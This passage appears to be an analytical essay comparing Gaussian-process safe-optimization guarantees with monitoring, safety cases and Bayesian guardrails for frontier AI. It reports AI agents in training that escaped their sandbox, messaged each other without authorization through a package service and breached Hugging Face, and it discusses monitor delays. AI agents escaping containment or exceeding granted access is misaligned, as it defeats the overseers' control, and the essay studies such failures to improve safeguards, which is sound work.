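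The function also kept changing. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model involved. SafeOpt assumes one system making one trial at a time, but these 1,200 agents shared their discoveries, so an action that was harmless one day could be dangerous the next because another agent had found a use for it.

Nobody had a suitable kernel or a bound on the norm. The agents used an internal service that supplied software packages as both a message board and a way onto the internet. A useful kernel would have had to place an ordinary package request far from one that reached the internet through the same service, though both looked like traffic to one server.

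Because so much was missing, a GP could not have provided a valid certificate for these actions, and the breach is not evidence that a GP would have prevented it. A rule that blocked every uncertified action would have stopped the agents, but it would also have stopped the evaluation.

Layered safeguards protect less when one flaw can defeat them all. Suppose three layers each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a thousand times. If a single flaw defeats all three in 5 percent of cases, the combined failure rate is at least 5 percent. In the July breach, one shared service undermined both the separation between agents and their isolation from the internet.

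### An alarm after the escape

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring on. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

That is a large improvement on eight days after the breach began, but the replay was an easy test because OpenAI had already studied the incident closely and used hindsight to sharpen the monitor for its own review. An incident in September is better evidence because it was new. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

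Both alerts came after the agents had crossed the boundary that the sandbox was supposed to enforce. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Even if both deadlines are met, an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computation it covers.

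How late a verdict can be depends on how fast the harm develops. An hour's delay is tolerable when an attack takes more than a day to build up, but a verdict that arrives an hour after a single command has deleted a customer's files is useless.

### What safety cases ask for

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI also calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement-learning run on its most capable models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behavior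 emerges at each level of capability.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the document must cover how the training discourages bad behavior, how the sandboxes contain it, and how monitoring catches it. Another staff member then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team must respond to it. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to halt every affected run.

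A safety case states its assumptions in writing, as a GP certificate does, but adds a plan for what to do when one fails. SafeOpt has no such plan, so if its lengthscale is too long, it keeps certifying trials. Something similar happened with the race car whose wrong GP parameters led to safety violations.

Safety is also judged before the trial here, but the trial is now a whole training run containing a vast number of actions. The proposal does not give a probability that holds across all of them, or a calculation of how far past evidence extends to a more capable model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before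 a model could advance from one stage to the next.

The main advantage of a theorem over a safety case is that anyone can check the step from its assumptions to its conclusion. In a safety case, that step is often a judgment too, made by people who work for the company that wants to train the model. The difference in reliability is easy to overstate. If a safety case rests on ten independent claims, each 99 percent likely to be true, and fails if any is false, it holds with a probability of about 90 percent. SafeOpt's theorem needs about eight assumptions, and its stated failure probability covers only unlucky noise, not false assumptions. If each assumption has an independent 99 percent chance of being true, a 99 percent guarantee drops to about 91 percent.

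### Rebuilding the guarantee

Some researchers think this isn't good enough for powerful systems, and that guarantees of the older kind need a new basis. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts that such a guarantee needs: a world model that predicts what an AI system's actions will do, a safety specification that sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

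SafeOpt has simpler versions of the same three parts. The kernel and the norm limit describe the world, the safety threshold is the specification, and the confidence bound is the verifier. Large models lack a kernel, and Dalrymple and colleagues would replace it with a far richer description of the world.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how a guardrail could estimate the risk of each action before an agent takes it. The guardrail keeps many hypotheses about how the world works and reweights them as data arrive. Averaging the risk over them can be dangerous. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.0001 under a hypothesis with a weight of 0.99, and 0.9 under another with a weight of 0.01. The average is about 0.009, so a rule that blocks risks above 1 percent would allow the action. The cautious alternative is to use the highest risk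 under any hypothesis that is still plausible, which is 0.9 here.

The guardrail must also decide when a hypothesis is implausible enough to ignore, and the gambler's-fortune argument used for the GP bound gives a threshold. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, then with probability at least 1 − δ its weight never falls below δw, however long the run lasts and however the agent chooses its actions. With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.0005. If the guardrail considers every hypothesis at or above that weight, then with probability at least 95% the true one is among them at every step and the guardrail never underestimates the risk.

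This restores the verdict before each action and validity at every step, without a kernel or norm. The user has to supply w instead, and a cautious choice can block more actions, much as with β. Up to 2,000 hypotheses can each have a weight of 0.0005, and any one can block an action.

Data reduce the weight of rival hypotheses only where the hypotheses disagree about something that has already happened. If a rival starts with the same weight as the true hypothesis and gives each observation half the probability that the true one does, its weight drops below 0.0005 after 11 observations. A rival that agrees with the true hypothesis about everything so far but predicts disaster from the first untried action loses no weight. Unless the user gave that rival a tiny weight at the start, the guardrail will block the action forever. The prior therefore has to determine what past results imply about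 untried actions, as the kernel does in a Gaussian process. If none of the hypotheses is true, w is zero and the guarantee provides no protection.

Bengio and colleagues leave practical guardrails as an open problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and other colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that could act as such a guardrail. It would explain observations and answer questions with explicit uncertainty, without pursuing goals of its own. A neural network would have to approximate the weights of the hypotheses, and the theorem doesn't cover the network's errors. ActSafe and SOOPER have the same gap where they replace GPs with neural networks.

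There is good reason to want these guarantees, since monitoring comes too late to prevent fast and irreversible harm. No one yet knows whether such a guarantee can be built for a large model.

### Guarantees that nobody had

A sceptic could reply that little would be lost, because most users of SafeOpt had already replaced the theorem's multiplier with a rule of thumb, so the theorem no longer applied to the cautious search they ran. On this view, OpenAI's red teams and alarms are no worse than SafeOpt as most people used it, and they already exist for the systems that people worry about.

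As history this is mostly right. No large model has ever run with a valid certificate, so its developers can't lose one.

But an unmet guarantee can still be useful. Fiedler and colleagues could measure what was wrong with β = 2 because the theorem specifies what β should be. They could then identify the norm as the unknown input and design LoSBO to work without it. If a monitoring system misses 5 percent of escapes, its engineers have no formula that relates that figure to the system's design or identifies which assumption to repair. They can only test the system and patch the flaws they find, and they may not find a flaw until there is a breach.

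### Where Gaussian processes still work

A third view is that the loss would be real but limited to areas where GPs already work, such as tuning drones, motors and accelerators. If researchers dropped these methods because they don't suit language models, engineers who tune these machines would have no obvious replacement. An ensemble needs more data than thirty flights provide, and a conformal method can be used only if some crashes are acceptable.

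The view seems correct for these machines, and making the assumptions easier to check on hardware is a sensible priority. The view is less convincing about where the boundary lies, because safe optimization could also adjust numerical settings around a large model, such as the limit on how many actions an agent may take without review. Many of these settings, such as the threshold for an alert, can be tuned on recorded activity, where a bad setting harms nobody, so safe exploration is needed only for settings that widen what the agent may do.

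For those few settings, the main obstacle in July was that safety readings took weeks to reach anyone who could interpret them. Monitoring that flags an escape within 15 minutes begins to supply faster readings. The monitor would still have to catch the harms that matter, because a GP trained on its reports would certify as safe the harmful behavior that the monitor misses.
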